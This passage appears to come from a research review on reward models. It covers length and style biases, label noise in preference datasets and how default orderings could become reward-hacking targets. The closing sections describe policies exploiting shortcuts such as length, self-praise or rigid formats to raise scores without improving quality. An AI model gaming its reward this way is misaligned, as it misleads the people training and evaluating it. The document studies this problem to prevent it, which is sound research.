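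A little evidence was often enough to overturn a preference for surface features. Warstadt and colleagues replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training examples with examples that fit only the grammatical rule. Networks pretrained on 1 billion words switched to the grammatical rule between 0.1% and 0.3%, and those pretrained on 10 or 100 million words switched between 0.3% and 1%. Those pretrained on 1 million words never fully switched. In one task, which paired irregular past-tense verbs with title case, RoBERTa-base switched with only 10 such examples in 10,000.

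Length was the weakest of the surface features. Most of the networks chose grammar over length even without any extra examples. Title case was by far the strongest, followed by the presence of "the" and word order. This is evidence against the idea that pretrained networks fall back on length whenever the labels allow it. However, the length rule in these tasks was a fixed threshold on the number of words in a sentence. A reward model's score can rise gradually over hundreds of words, which may be easier to learn.

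### The answer changes with the task and the seed

Later results with the same kind of task looked worse for grammar. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2023 competition to pretrain language models on at most 100 million words. The organisers tested the entries on six ambiguous tasks, and ran RoBERTa-base and Llama 2 70B, a much larger model from Meta, for comparison. The table gives their scores alongside those of two winning entries, ELC-BERT and Contextualizer. The "control" feature separates sentences like "Sue is eager to sleep" from ones like "Sue is likely to sleep", where Sue isn't the one who finds it likely.

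| Grammatical feature | Surface feature | Llama 2 70B | RoBERTa-base | ELC-BERT | Contextualizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Contains "the" | 0.93 | 0.46 | −0.51 | 0.88 |
| Control | "The" before "a" | 0.23 | −0.58 | −0.46 | 0.71 |
| Main verb in "-ing" | Contains "the" | −0.77 | −0.95 | 0.71 | −0.32 |
| Main verb in "-ing" | "The" before "a" | −0.96 | −0.94 | 0.97 | 0.30 |
| Adjective | Contains "the" | −0.19 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
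| Adjective | "The" before "a" | −0.74 | −0.57 | −0.53 | −0.35 |
| Average | | −0.24 | −0.37 | 0.10 | 0.24 |

Most leading entries had negative averages, so they usually preferred surface features to grammar. Llama 2 was pretrained on about 2 trillion tokens and still averaged −0.24, so more pretraining doesn't reliably produce a preference for grammar. RoBERTa-base averaged −0.37, although it had leaned towards grammar in 2020. The competition tested fewer features and left out length, which models had tended to pass over in favor of grammar, so the two averages measure different things.

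The individual scores are more informative than the averages. Llama 2 followed grammar almost perfectly in the first task and word order almost perfectly in the fourth, while ELC-BERT leaned toward the competing feature in both. A general preference for surface or meaning would not produce this pattern, so each network seems to have its own ranking of particular features.

Some of that variation may come from the random seed. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained small language models from scratch to turn statements into questions. Moving the first auxiliary verb or moving the main clause's auxiliary verb turns "The dog is barking" into "Is the dog barking?". The two rules give different results for "The dog that has eaten is barking", where moving the first auxiliary gives the ungrammatical "Has the dog that eaten is barking?".

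The study trained 80 models that differed only in their seeds. With some mixtures of training sentences, the models clustered near 0% or 100% correct on sentences that separate the rules. Model size also affected the results. On one mixture, models with three layers scored around 70%, which means they applied neither rule consistently, while most models with six layers scored 100% and a few scored 0%.

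The training sentences can influence which rule a model learns even when their labels fit more than one. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) found that a larger share of sentences with a clause embedded in the middle led models to the grammatical rule, while simpler sentences led them to the word-order rule, even though both rules gave the right answer on every training example. Similarly, the responses that developers choose to compare could affect whether a reward model relies on length or meaning, even if the labels fit both.

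### Ambiguous examples in a prompt

Large language models can also learn a task from examples in their prompt, without any change to their weights. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023), Si, Friedman and colleagues prompted two versions of GPT-3 with sets of 16 ambiguous examples. In one set, the eight texts labelled 1 might be positive film reviews and the eight labelled 0 negative restaurant reviews, so the label could stand for sentiment or for topic. The researchers then tested the models on 1,200 texts for which the two rules gave different labels, such as positive restaurant reviews.

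The original GPT-3 and the instruction-tuned version both strongly favoured sentiment over length, punctuation and single words such as "food". They differed when the task was to judge whether one sentence implies another, or whether a passage supports a "yes" answer to a question. On these two tasks, the original tended to use shallow features such as shared words, while the instruction-tuned version used the intended meaning. On a collection of online comments, neither version showed a clear preference between toxicity and alternatives such as length.

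Averaged over all tasks except sentiment, the original model followed the intended feature in 39.5% of test cases and the instruction-tuned model in 59.1%. Si and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may have exposed the model to similar tasks. It may not explain the whole gap, because the two models also differed in their pretraining data. If instruction tuning does explain most of the gap, reward models built on instruction-tuned models would be more likely to start out favouring meaning.

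These preferences could be hard to override. The instruction-tuned model kept following sentiment even when the prompt told it to use punctuation, or included examples that fitted only the punctuation rule. RoBERTa had needed very few such examples to switch rules, but it updated its weights over thousands of examples, whereas GPT-3 had only 16.

When neither feature is the obvious one to use, the network may have no default. *Formality is Favored* (2024) fine-tuned language models on texts that gave conflicting facts and marked each side with features such as the name of the source. When the rest of the data supported both sides equally often, the models' preference score was close to 0.5, meaning no preference. When it supported one side nine times as often, the models came to favour that side, but the preference kept growing until the tenth pass through the data, and reward models are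 usually trained for only one.

All of these language models are old, and none of the experiments trained a reward head. However, *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study of reward models, suggests that they can learn something other than the intended rule. It tested how reward models generalise across 69 changes between training and test data. By default, the models favoured personas that resemble internet text instead of learning to judge whether a response follows instructions. This is closer to a preference for familiar text than to one for length.

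### Length in current reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured length bias in five public reward models while holding correctness fixed. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempt each problem in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, 100 times. For each problem they kept one correct and one incorrect solution, which averaged 171 and 184 words. They then asked the same model to rewrite the correct solution at two to three times the length without changing the answer. These rewrites averaged 477 words.

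A reward model that ignored length should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often in both versions, but none of the five models did.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution scored above incorrect | Verbose correct solution scored above incorrect | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 points |
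| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 points |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, couldn't tell correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length, but it scored the correct solution higher 84% of the time when that solution was much longer. Testing it only on verbose correct solutions would have made it look good at mathematics. Removing a single verbosity-related direction from its last hidden state eliminated almost the whole gap, so that direction seems to account for most of the effect.

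The four newer models moved the other way, and sometimes scored a wrong solution above a correct but wordy one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for long answers, which may have overcorrected for it. The rewriting could also have made the solutions worse, because a small model that has to triple the length of a finished solution may well add repetition or errors, which a capable reward model should penalize. The experiment shows how the models react to verbose rewriting, and length is only one part of that.

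Other measurements in the same paper give different signs. The researchers correlated length with score on RewardBench 2, a newer version of RewardBench, across all responses together. They also generated 64 responses to each of several hundred prompts and calculated the correlation within each prompt, which matters for best-of-n. One set of prompts came from AlpacaEval, a collection of general requests, and the other from GSM8K.

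| Reward model | RewardBench 2, all responses together | AlpacaEval, within each prompt | GSM8K, within each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.47 | 0.09 | −0.02 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.30 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.37 | −0.06 | 0.03 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

Only DeBERTa favoured longer responses in every test. The AllenAI model had the largest drop on verbose solutions but a clearly positive correlation on RewardBench 2. Its two correlations within prompts were close to zero. A reward model may not have the same length bias in every test. Part of the RewardBench 2 correlation could come from differences between prompts, as in Wu's figures, or from better answers containing more detail.

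### A default, or a habit learned from the labels?

DeBERTa was at chance on correctness but still had a strong ordering. On RewardBench 2, it barely separated better responses from worse ones, with average scores of 0.514 and 0.509. The ordering could be a default, but it could also come from training, because DeBERTa learned from real preferences and its developers did nothing to remove length bias. If those preference labels favoured longer responses, the model could have learned to favour length without learning to check mathematics.

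Two of the newer models, Skywork-Llama-8B and AllenAI-Llama-8B, share a base, Llama 3.1 8B, but different developers trained them on different data. On AlpacaEval, longer responses tended to score higher with the Skywork model and slightly lower with the AllenAI one. The three Skywork models share a training procedure but have different bases, and longer responses tended to score higher with all three. Five models are weak evidence, but the results suggest that whether longer responses score higher or lower depends more on training than on the base.

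If curating the data removes the link between length and preference, the labels still carry information about quality but none about length. A strong default of "longer is better" should then reappear, since nothing in the labels opposes it. In the newer models, however, the correlations within prompts ranged only from −0.06 to 0.13. Curation may not have removed the link exactly, and a slight tilt towards short answers could have hidden a default.

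A version of the ambiguous-label design could measure whether reward models favor longer or shorter answers. Researchers would train one group of models on pairs in which the correct answer is always longer, and another on pairs in which it is always shorter. They would then test each group on pairs that break its training pattern. If length is only an easy feature to learn, both groups should choose by length equally often, in opposite directions. If the base model is already biased toward long answers, the group trained on longer correct answers should choose by length more often than the other. Repeating this with several seeds and base models would show how general the bias is.

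Hedging is more likely than length to shift reward models' scores in a consistent direction. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of correct answers, the accuracy of all five reward models fell by 9 to 31 points. The effect of answer order was less consistent, since DeBERTa was most accurate when the correct option came last in a list, while the other four did better when it came first. All five models may have learned to penalize hedging from annotators who dislike it, so the shared drop in accuracy doesn't prove that networks penalize hedging by default, but the effect is worth measuring in reward models trained on random labels.

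The same paper partly tests whether reward models favour text familiar to their own base model. The researchers calculated how probable each response was under one language model compared with nine others, and correlated this with the reward. For all five reward models, the highest positive correlation was with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, at 0.18 to 0.37, although none of them was built on it. Skywork-Qwen-8B had a correlation of only 0.06 with its base model, Qwen3-8B, and 0.17 with a Llama model. Preferences for particular styles evidently don't have to come from the base model. Because the measure compares language models with one another, it can't detect a preference for text that is probable under all of them.

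"Longer is better" is therefore better described as one direction a network's length preference can take than as a general default of pretrained networks. The main evidence for a default is still that reward models trained on uninformative labels by Afsharrad and colleagues and by Wu tended to score elaborate or longer responses higher. That is compatible with some base models weakly favoring length. DeBERTa's much stronger preference for length, and the reversal in newer models on verbose solutions, are easier to explain by the preference data those models learned from.

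## What does a reward model rely on as the labels get noisier?

Label noise that affects all pairs equally weakens everything a reward model learns by about the same factor, so it doesn't by itself make the model rely more on length relative to quality. That shift happens when annotators make most of their mistakes on pairs whose quality is hard to judge, or when too little usable data remains for the model to learn subtler features.

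### Uniform noise

Suppose annotators prefer response A with probability σ(m), where m is the margin that a reward model would learn from their labels. If someone then reverses each label with probability ε, A wins with probability

(1 − ε)σ(m) + ε(1 − σ(m)) = ½ + (1 − 2ε)(σ(m) − ½).

Flipping therefore multiplies the distance from ½ by 1 − 2ε. For small margins, σ(m) is close to ½ + m/4, so the best-fitting margin is about (1 − 2ε)m. In a linear reward head, the slope on every feature shrinks by the same factor, which is 0.4 at a 30% flip rate. The margin of 0.8 between the two answers about the sky would fall to 0.31.

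Label noise shrinks large margins more than small ones, because the noisy margin can never exceed log((1 − ε)/ε), where ε is the flip rate. At a 30% flip rate that limit is 0.85, and a clean margin of 4 falls to 0.81. The better response still scores higher at any flip rate below 50%.

Label noise shrinks each slope but not its random error. With margins near zero, the variance of that error is still about 4/(nλ) for n pairs and a feature with eigenvalue λ. The squared slope is multiplied by (1 − 2ε)², so n noisy pairs determine the slope, relative to its size, about as precisely as (1 − 2ε)²n clean ones.

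| Flip rate | Slopes, as a share of their original size | Share of clean pairs with the same value | Equivalent for HH-RLHF's 160,800 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 64% | 102,900 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 36% | 57,900 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 16% | 25,700 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 4% | 6,400 |
| 45% | 0.1 | 1% | 1,600 |
| 50% | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The last column still applies even though HH-RLHF is already noisy. If its original flip rate is ε₀, the combined factor is (1 − 2ε₀)(1 − 2ε), so the extra flips remove the same share of the information that was there. However, these shares are for weak preferences. A pair with a clean margin of 2 keeps only about 7% of its information at a 30% flip rate.

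As the labels get noisier, a reward model's weights on quality and length shrink together. With 30% of the labels flipped, a head with a weight of 1 on quality and 0.25 on length ends up with about 0.4 and 0.1, and it ranks responses almost exactly as before. The part of the ordering that never came from the labels' content becomes relatively larger. A linear head trained to convergence on HH-RLHF picks up a margin variance of about 0.10 by chance. If the informative part of its margins has a variance of 1 with the original labels, that variance falls to about 0.16 when 30% of them are flipped and about 0.04 when 40% are. At 40%, most of the variation in margins is therefore due to chance. Anything that survives from the starting weights also makes up a larger share of the margins.

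### When noise favours length

In a hypothetical dataset, half the pairs differ only in accuracy and the other half only in length. Annotators choose the more accurate response 80% of the time and the longer one 60% of the time. Checking accuracy takes more effort than comparing lengths, so tired annotators might reverse 40% of their choices on the accuracy pairs and none on the length pairs, which would reverse 20% of all labels. The table compares this with reversing 20% of the labels in each half.

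| Labels | Margin for accuracy | Margin for length | Result when the accurate response is the shorter one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.39 | 0.41 | Accurate response ahead by 0.98 |
| 20% reversed evenly | 0.75 | 0.24 | Accurate response ahead by 0.51 |
| 20% reversed, all on accuracy pairs | 0.24 | 0.41 | Longer response ahead by 0.16 |

The overall flip rate is the same in the last two rows, but only the uneven noise changes the winner. Here the model learned the value of length from labels that were still informative about length, rather than falling back on a default.

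Too little data can produce a similar result even when every label is equally likely to be flipped. Suppose a reward model has 10,000 pairs and can estimate a feature's typical effect on the margin with a standard error of about 0.02. Length has a typical effect of 0.4 and a subtle cue to factual error has one of 0.1, so the model can detect both from clean labels. At a 40% flip rate, the effects fall to 0.08 and 0.02. The length effect is still four standard errors from zero, but the model would learn the factual cue with the wrong sign about one time in six. Any feature with a strong effect has this advantage, and if length had the weaker effect, noise would obscure it first.

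Short training also favours axes along which responses differ widely, whatever the flip rate. Noise changes this effect only if it leads developers to stop training sooner, for instance because validation accuracy peaks earlier.

### Flipping labels on purpose

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of pairs from four public datasets. They write that performance is unaffected until 30% to 40% of labels are flipped. But their figures for a 30% flip rate, given as the share of the model's best accuracy that remained, show a modest loss in most cases and a large one in a few.

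| Base model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | LMSYS | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million parameters | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

These percentages overstate how robust the models are, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. A model that starts at 70% and keeps 90% of that accuracy falls to 63%, losing 7 of its 20 points above chance. A model that starts at 65% and keeps 78.9% falls to 51%, losing about 14 of its 15 points above chance.

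The same paper allows a rough check of the sample-size formula. With unaltered labels, 10% to 25% of HH-RLHF was enough to reach more than 95% of full accuracy, depending on the base model. By the formula, flipping 30% of the labels should leave the equivalent of 16% of the data, so the HH-RLHF models should have kept roughly 95% of their full accuracy. They kept between 79% and 93%. The formula probably overstates the effective sample size for pairs with a clear winner, and the models may also have memorised some of the flipped labels.

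Confidence fell much as the formula for margins suggests. As Shen and colleagues flipped more labels, the predicted probability that the chosen response wins moved toward one half, and few predictions reversed. With 30% of UltraFeedback's labels flipped, the calibration error (the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual win rates) fell from 0.183 to 0.086. This drop doesn't show that the model improved, because a model that always predicts one half can have a calibration error of zero.

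None of these measurements show whether the models relied more on length. The results from Afsharrad and colleagues and from Wu don't settle the question either, since neither shows a clear trend. Both studies applied noise evenly, so shrinking slopes alone would not have explained a steady rise.

### When quality is hard to learn

Naturally noisy datasets are a better place to look for uneven noise. *A Long Way to Go* trained reward models on three of them. WebGPT has human judgements of long answers, Stack takes its preferences from upvotes on technical answers, and RLCD pairs responses that a language model wrote under better and worse instructions. Margins on most training pairs stayed near zero over several passes, so the models learned little from them.

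The researchers also balanced each dataset by discarding pairs until the longer response won as often as the shorter one at every size of length difference. The correlations below are between score and length among eight responses to the same prompt.

| Dataset | Longer response preferred | Accuracy | Length correlation | Accuracy after balancing | Length correlation after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
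| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 | 52.6% | −0.13 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 | 61.9% | −0.09 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 | 73.1% | 0.62 |

WebGPT's annotators had the weakest preference for long answers, yet its reward model had the strongest length correlation and the lowest accuracy. We would expect this if quality was hard to learn from WebGPT's labels and length was easy. Three datasets that differ in many other ways can't establish the pattern, but the balancing experiment supports it. When balancing removed the link between length and preference, accuracy on WebGPT fell almost to chance, although the model also had fewer pairs to learn from. On RLCD the length correlation hardly changed, perhaps because longer answers tend to have other features that the labels favoured.

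To find out how much a learned reward contributes beyond length, the researchers replaced it with a formula that depended only on length. The score was highest at a target length of 120 to 250 tokens, depending on the dataset, and fell on either side. They trained policies on this formula with the usual KL penalty and had simulated annotators compare the policies' outputs with the starting model's.

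| Dataset | Win rate with the learned reward | Win rate with the length formula | Win rate for the longest of eight samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% | 52% |

The simulated annotators may favour length, but that can't fully explain the length formula's wins. On WebGPT, the longest of eight samples averaged 141 tokens and lost slightly more often than it won, while answers from the policy trained on the formula averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time. Without the KL penalty, the formula's win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. The researchers suspect that the penalty discourages repetition and other padding, so the policy lengthens its answers by making them more descriptive.

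Most of the gain in learned reward on WebGPT and RLCD also came from output length. When the researchers compared outputs of similar length from before and after training, the remaining gain was 2% of the total on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

The scores of a reward model trained on Anthropic's harmlessness labels had a correlation of about −0.3 with response length, since a short refusal is often the harmless response. The direction of the length effect evidently depended on the labels.

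### More data, less length

If noise is equivalent to losing data, adding data should reduce the reliance on easy features. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million pairs of StackExchange answers, using votes as labels. They measured how closely each model's choices matched two simple rules, picking the longer answer and picking the one with more Markdown.

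On held-out StackExchange pairs, both correlations tended to fall with more data and with larger models. But they stayed higher than the correlations between the same rules and the actual votes, so the models still relied on style more than the votes justified.

Very early in training, a model was right on 82% of pairs where voters preferred the longer answer and 57% of pairs where they preferred the shorter one. Always picking the longer answer would score 100% and 0%, so the model was already using a good deal besides length. As training continued, its accuracy stayed about level where voters preferred the longer answer, and rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training pairs where they preferred the shorter one.

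The trend also appeared on other prompts. When Wang and colleagues used the reward models to pick the best of 256 responses on two chat benchmarks, the chosen responses got shorter as reward training went on, and the 72-billion-parameter model chose shorter ones than the 7-billion-parameter model.

These results fit the idea that models learn strong, simple features first and subtler ones later. By the sample-size formula, 15 million pairs with 40% of their labels flipped would be equivalent to about 600,000 unflipped pairs, so a model trained on them should resemble an earlier checkpoint and rely more on length. But this comparison with noise is an inference, because the study didn't flip any labels and its later checkpoints had trained for more steps as well as on more data.

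### How noisy are real preference labels?

Published estimates of label noise in HH-RLHF range from about 25% to 39%, but they measure different things. At 25% noise, the dataset's 160,800 pairs would be as useful as about 40,000 clean ones, and at 39%, about 8,000.

| Method | Estimate for HH-RLHF | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Reward models trained on the labels | 25% | Pairs on which the models disagree with the label |
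| Cleanlab, a tool for finding label errors | 39% | Labels that look doubtful to the tool |
| Agreement between researchers and annotators, 63% | 25% to 37% | Errors needed to produce that much disagreement |

The 25% figure comes from *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). They trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the pairs in a different order, and averaged the ten margins for every pair. About a quarter of the averages were negative, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected response higher. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, followed this approach with a single reward model and also got 25%, and 20% for a dataset of Reddit summaries. The agreement suggests that the method is stable, but it isn't independent evidence for the figure because both papers used the same method.

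When a reward model disagrees with a label, the label may still be correct. If people prefer one response 60% of the time, 40% of honest labels will contradict a perfect reward model. Memorisation, by contrast, hides wrong labels, because a model that has fitted a wrong label no longer disagrees with it.

Xu and colleagues reversed the labels their model disagreed with. This could reinforce a length bias. If the model's confident mistakes are mostly on pairs where annotators chose the shorter response, as they were in *A Long Way to Go*, the reversal changes correct labels to favor the longer response. On HH-RLHF, the reversal seems to have helped overall. The win rate of a policy trained on the labels rose from 51.0% to 55.7%, with a judge whose instructions asked for concise answers. On the summaries, it rose from 59.4% to 60.2%.

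The 39% comes from Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*. They list 321,600 samples for HH-RLHF, exactly twice its number of pairs, which suggests that they judged each response on its own as "chosen" or "rejected". That is much harder than comparing two responses. Suppose a response is better than a share q of its possible rivals and is paired with one at random. It is chosen with probability q, so the best guess from that response alone is wrong with probability q or 1 − q, whichever is smaller. This error rate averages 25% over all responses, even if every label is correct.

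This may also explain why Pan and colleagues report 48% for SHP, a collection of Reddit preferences, but only 6% for UltraFeedback. GPT-4 rated each UltraFeedback response separately, so the dataset is a fairer test of a method that looks at one response at a time. A low figure could also mean that GPT-4's ratings are easy to predict, whether or not they are right.

Agreement between people gives another estimate, with assumptions of its own. If two annotators independently err at rate ε, they agree with probability (1 − ε)² + ε², which works out to

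2 × agreement − 1 = (1 − 2ε)².

Wang and colleagues cite an average agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers. The error rate ε is about 25% if both groups err equally often, and 37% if only the crowd workers err. Both estimates count differences of taste as mistakes.

A reward model's reliance on length depends more on which pairs are mislabelled than on how many are. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 relabel the validation pairs and compared its labels with the originals. Agreement was 95.6% on the 500 pairs for which the ten reward models most strongly favoured the chosen response, 54.4% on pairs with margins near zero, and 16.4% on the 500 for which they most strongly favoured the rejected one. Part of the disagreement near zero comes from uncertainty in GPT-4's own labels on close calls. Even so, label noise in HH-RLHF is clearly uneven, and much of it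 is in pairs whose responses are hard to rank.

They also sorted the training pairs by margin and trained a new reward model on each tenth. The models trained on the lowest two tenths did worse than guessing, and reversing those labels made them useful. The models trained on the next two tenths, where margins were near zero, were right about half the time. These are close to reward models trained on naturally uninformative labels. Selecting pairs by margin helps produce that accuracy, because near-zero margins pick out pairs on which everything the ten original models had learned, including any preference for length, roughly cancels out. Measuring how the models trained on near-zero margins rank responses by length would be an easy and interesting test of default orderings.

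### When the label depends on who wrote the response

Labels that are noisy about quality can still be perfectly consistent about something else, such as which model wrote the response. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) generated two responses to each prompt, one with a larger model and one with a smaller model from the same family, and always marked the larger model's response as chosen. These labels matched GPT-4o's judgement on 80.5% of pairs. If GPT-4o were always right, the labels' flip rate would be 19.5% for quality and zero for authorship.

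The labels worked well in their DPO experiments. Training an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer responses from Qwen 2.5 3B over those from the 1.5B version raised its average over eleven benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. The much more expensive data from the model's original developers, which used responses from large models and GPT-4o as the judge, gave 63.0. Relabelling the small models' responses with GPT-4o gave 62.9.

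Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) got worse results from the same recipe in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. When they trained OLMo2-1B on preference data in which many models wrote the responses and a language model judged them, its average over four benchmarks rose by 4.8 points. When they regenerated the responses with a single pair of models, the average changed by −0.1 points across the pairs they tried. Other trained models showed a similar shortfall. The two studies used different prompts, policies and pairs of models, so their results don't contradict each other, but the method is less dependable than the first results suggested.

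The proposed explanation is that a single pair of models makes style a reliable clue to the label. If the larger model uses some stylistic feature in a share p₁ of its responses and the smaller one in a share p₂, a rule based on that feature alone picks the chosen response with accuracy

½ + ½ |p₁ − p₂|.

If the shares are 70% and 30%, the rule is right 70% of the time. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because the gap is a property of the two models. The totals can also hide a gap if the larger model uses more bullet points in mathematics and fewer in code.

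Curci and colleagues tested this on GSM8K problems with a simple classifier that used only formatting, such as bold text and hash marks, and not length. It ranked a random chosen response above a random rejected one 83% of the time for one pair of models and 100% for another, which they picked to show how extreme the problem can get. Length was a strong clue for some model pairs and useless for others. The chosen response was longer 81% to 87% of the time for pairs from the Qwen3 and Gemma 2 families, including Qwen3 32B with 0.6B, the pair that the developers of SmolLM 3 and Olmo 3 used. For the OLMo 2 pairs it was longer only 44% to 48% of the time, and those data still gave poor results.

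During training, policies ranked single-pair data correctly far more often than the judged data, but their benchmark scores didn't improve to match. This is consistent with a policy learning to recognise which model wrote a response. Curci and colleagues also tried drawing responses from nine models, which should make any one model's habits less predictive. This improved the average gain for three of the four models they trained, though the gain remained well below that from judged data. They didn't test whether removing the stylistic clues would restore performance.

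In a small experiment, Geng and colleagues showed that a policy can greatly exaggerate a stylistic difference between chosen and rejected responses. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with DPO on pairs in which the chosen response had three bold headings and the rejected one had two. The model went from writing 5.9 headings per response to 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. With the preference reversed, it wrote 1.1. When both responses had three headings, so that the labels carried no information about headings, it wrote 6.1, almost the same as before training.

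## Do these default orderings become targets for reward hacking?

Default orderings can become targets for reward hacking, even when the scores barely differ, but nobody seems to have tested this directly. Reward hacking means raising a reward model's score without raising the quality that the score should measure. The obvious test would be to train a policy on a reward model trained with random labels. Afsharrad and colleagues report only benchmark accuracies for their random-label reward models, so for now the answer has to come from arithmetic and from policies trained on reward models with informative labels.

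A default ordering can become a systematic target only if the policy can move along the ordered axis, for instance by writing longer answers. The optimiser must also respond to score differences as small as those the reward model produces, and the same end of the axis must score higher from run to run.

A policy will follow whichever sign its reward has, so the sign doesn't have to be stable across reward models for a policy to exploit it. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) rewarded a policy with the output of a value network that favoured short answers, and varied the length correction across four runs. With no correction, responses became 35% shorter. With the full correction, the reward favoured long answers and responses became 34% longer. The two intermediate corrections changed length by −4% and +13%. Stability matters for predicting whether the same hack will appear the next time someone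 trains a reward model.

### Room to move

Most policies can easily change the length of their answers, but some patterns are harder to produce. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied policies whose reward favoured a known shortcut, such as a particular tone, self-praise or a rigid format. Once hacking began, use of the shortcut rose by at least 40% within 100 steps in every run except one that rewarded the rigid format. The policy in that run, Qwen3-4B, produced the format in only 66% of 300 separate attempts, but did much better with the other shortcuts.

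A policy also learns only from the responses it samples. If none of its sixteen answers to a prompt contains a bullet point, a reward for bullet points has no effect on that prompt. In their work on reward variance, Razin and colleagues conclude that a reward model can train one language model well and another poorly, because the variance depends on what each language model writes. An ordering by length would most affect a policy whose answers already vary a lot in length. Short training on random labels favours the axes along which responses differ most, so a policy can probably follow the resulting orderings.

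### When tiny margins matter

Suppose a policy's answers to a prompt average 400 tokens, with a standard deviation of 100, and the reward model's scores have a correlation of 0.16 with length. The 0.16 is the lower of Wu's two rank correlations for models trained with half the labels swapped. We can take the spread of the scores from the linear head trained to convergence on random labels for HH-RLHF. Its margins had a variance of about 0.10, so the standard deviation of a single score is about 0.22.

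Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy multiplies each response's probability by e^(score/β). If scores and lengths are normally distributed, this raises the average length by

correlation × (standard deviation of scores) / β

standard deviations. With β = 1, that is 0.16 × 0.22, or about 0.036 standard deviations, which is less than 4 tokens.

The spread of the scores doesn't affect best-of-16 selection. *Whether or Where?* (2026) points out that any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves the selection unchanged. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean on average, so the selected answer is longer than average by 0.16 × 1.77, or 0.28 standard deviations, which is 28 tokens.

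Some training methods ignore scale too. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the policy samples a group of responses to each prompt, and each response gets an advantage:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. In large groups, dividing the scores by their standard deviation has the same effect as multiplying β by that standard deviation, so the spread of the scores cancels out. The table compares the methods for the original scores and for scores a thousand times smaller.

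| Method | Added length, scores with a spread of 0.22 | Added length, scores with a spread of 0.00022 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy under a KL penalty, β = 1 | 4 tokens | 0.004 tokens |
| Optimal policy under GRPO, β = 1 | 16 tokens | 16 tokens |
| Best-of-16 | 28 tokens | 28 tokens |

Best-of-16 would add 69 tokens with Wu's higher correlation of 0.39. With the original scores, weakening the plain KL penalty to a β of about 0.13 would allow as much drift as best-of-16.

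*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives an example of the effect of dividing by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. One group of responses has rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, and another has 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. The differences in the first group are ten times larger, but both groups end up with advantages of about −1.2, 0 and 1.2. When the researchers only subtracted the average, rewards rose faster and peaked higher.

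*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats a score as the sum of true quality and noise. GRPO gives every prompt the same total influence, even when a prompt's responses are equally good and their scores differ only by noise. Removing the division by the standard deviation raised the win rate of a policy trained on a Bradley-Terry-style reward from 57.0% to 61.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0. The change had little effect on mathematics problems, where the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. Independent noise partly cancels over many prompts, but a default ordering by length would do more damage because the longer answer would tend to get the higher advantage across prompts.

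Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch helps only if some prompts have informative scores. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows that when the differences within a group are mostly estimation noise, group-wise division still gives advantages of ordinary size, with signs determined by chance. Batch-wise division shrinks these advantages relative to those for prompts with larger differences, which would help if annotators had guessed on only a few prompts. If every label was random, the scores in the whole batch have a small spread, and dividing by it brings the advantages produced by the default ordering back to ordinary size.

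Leaving out the division may not restore the effect of scale either, because with Adam, multiplying every reward by a constant hardly changes the training steps. The constant matters only if the loss contains another term, such as a KL penalty.

### Errors that come with the base model

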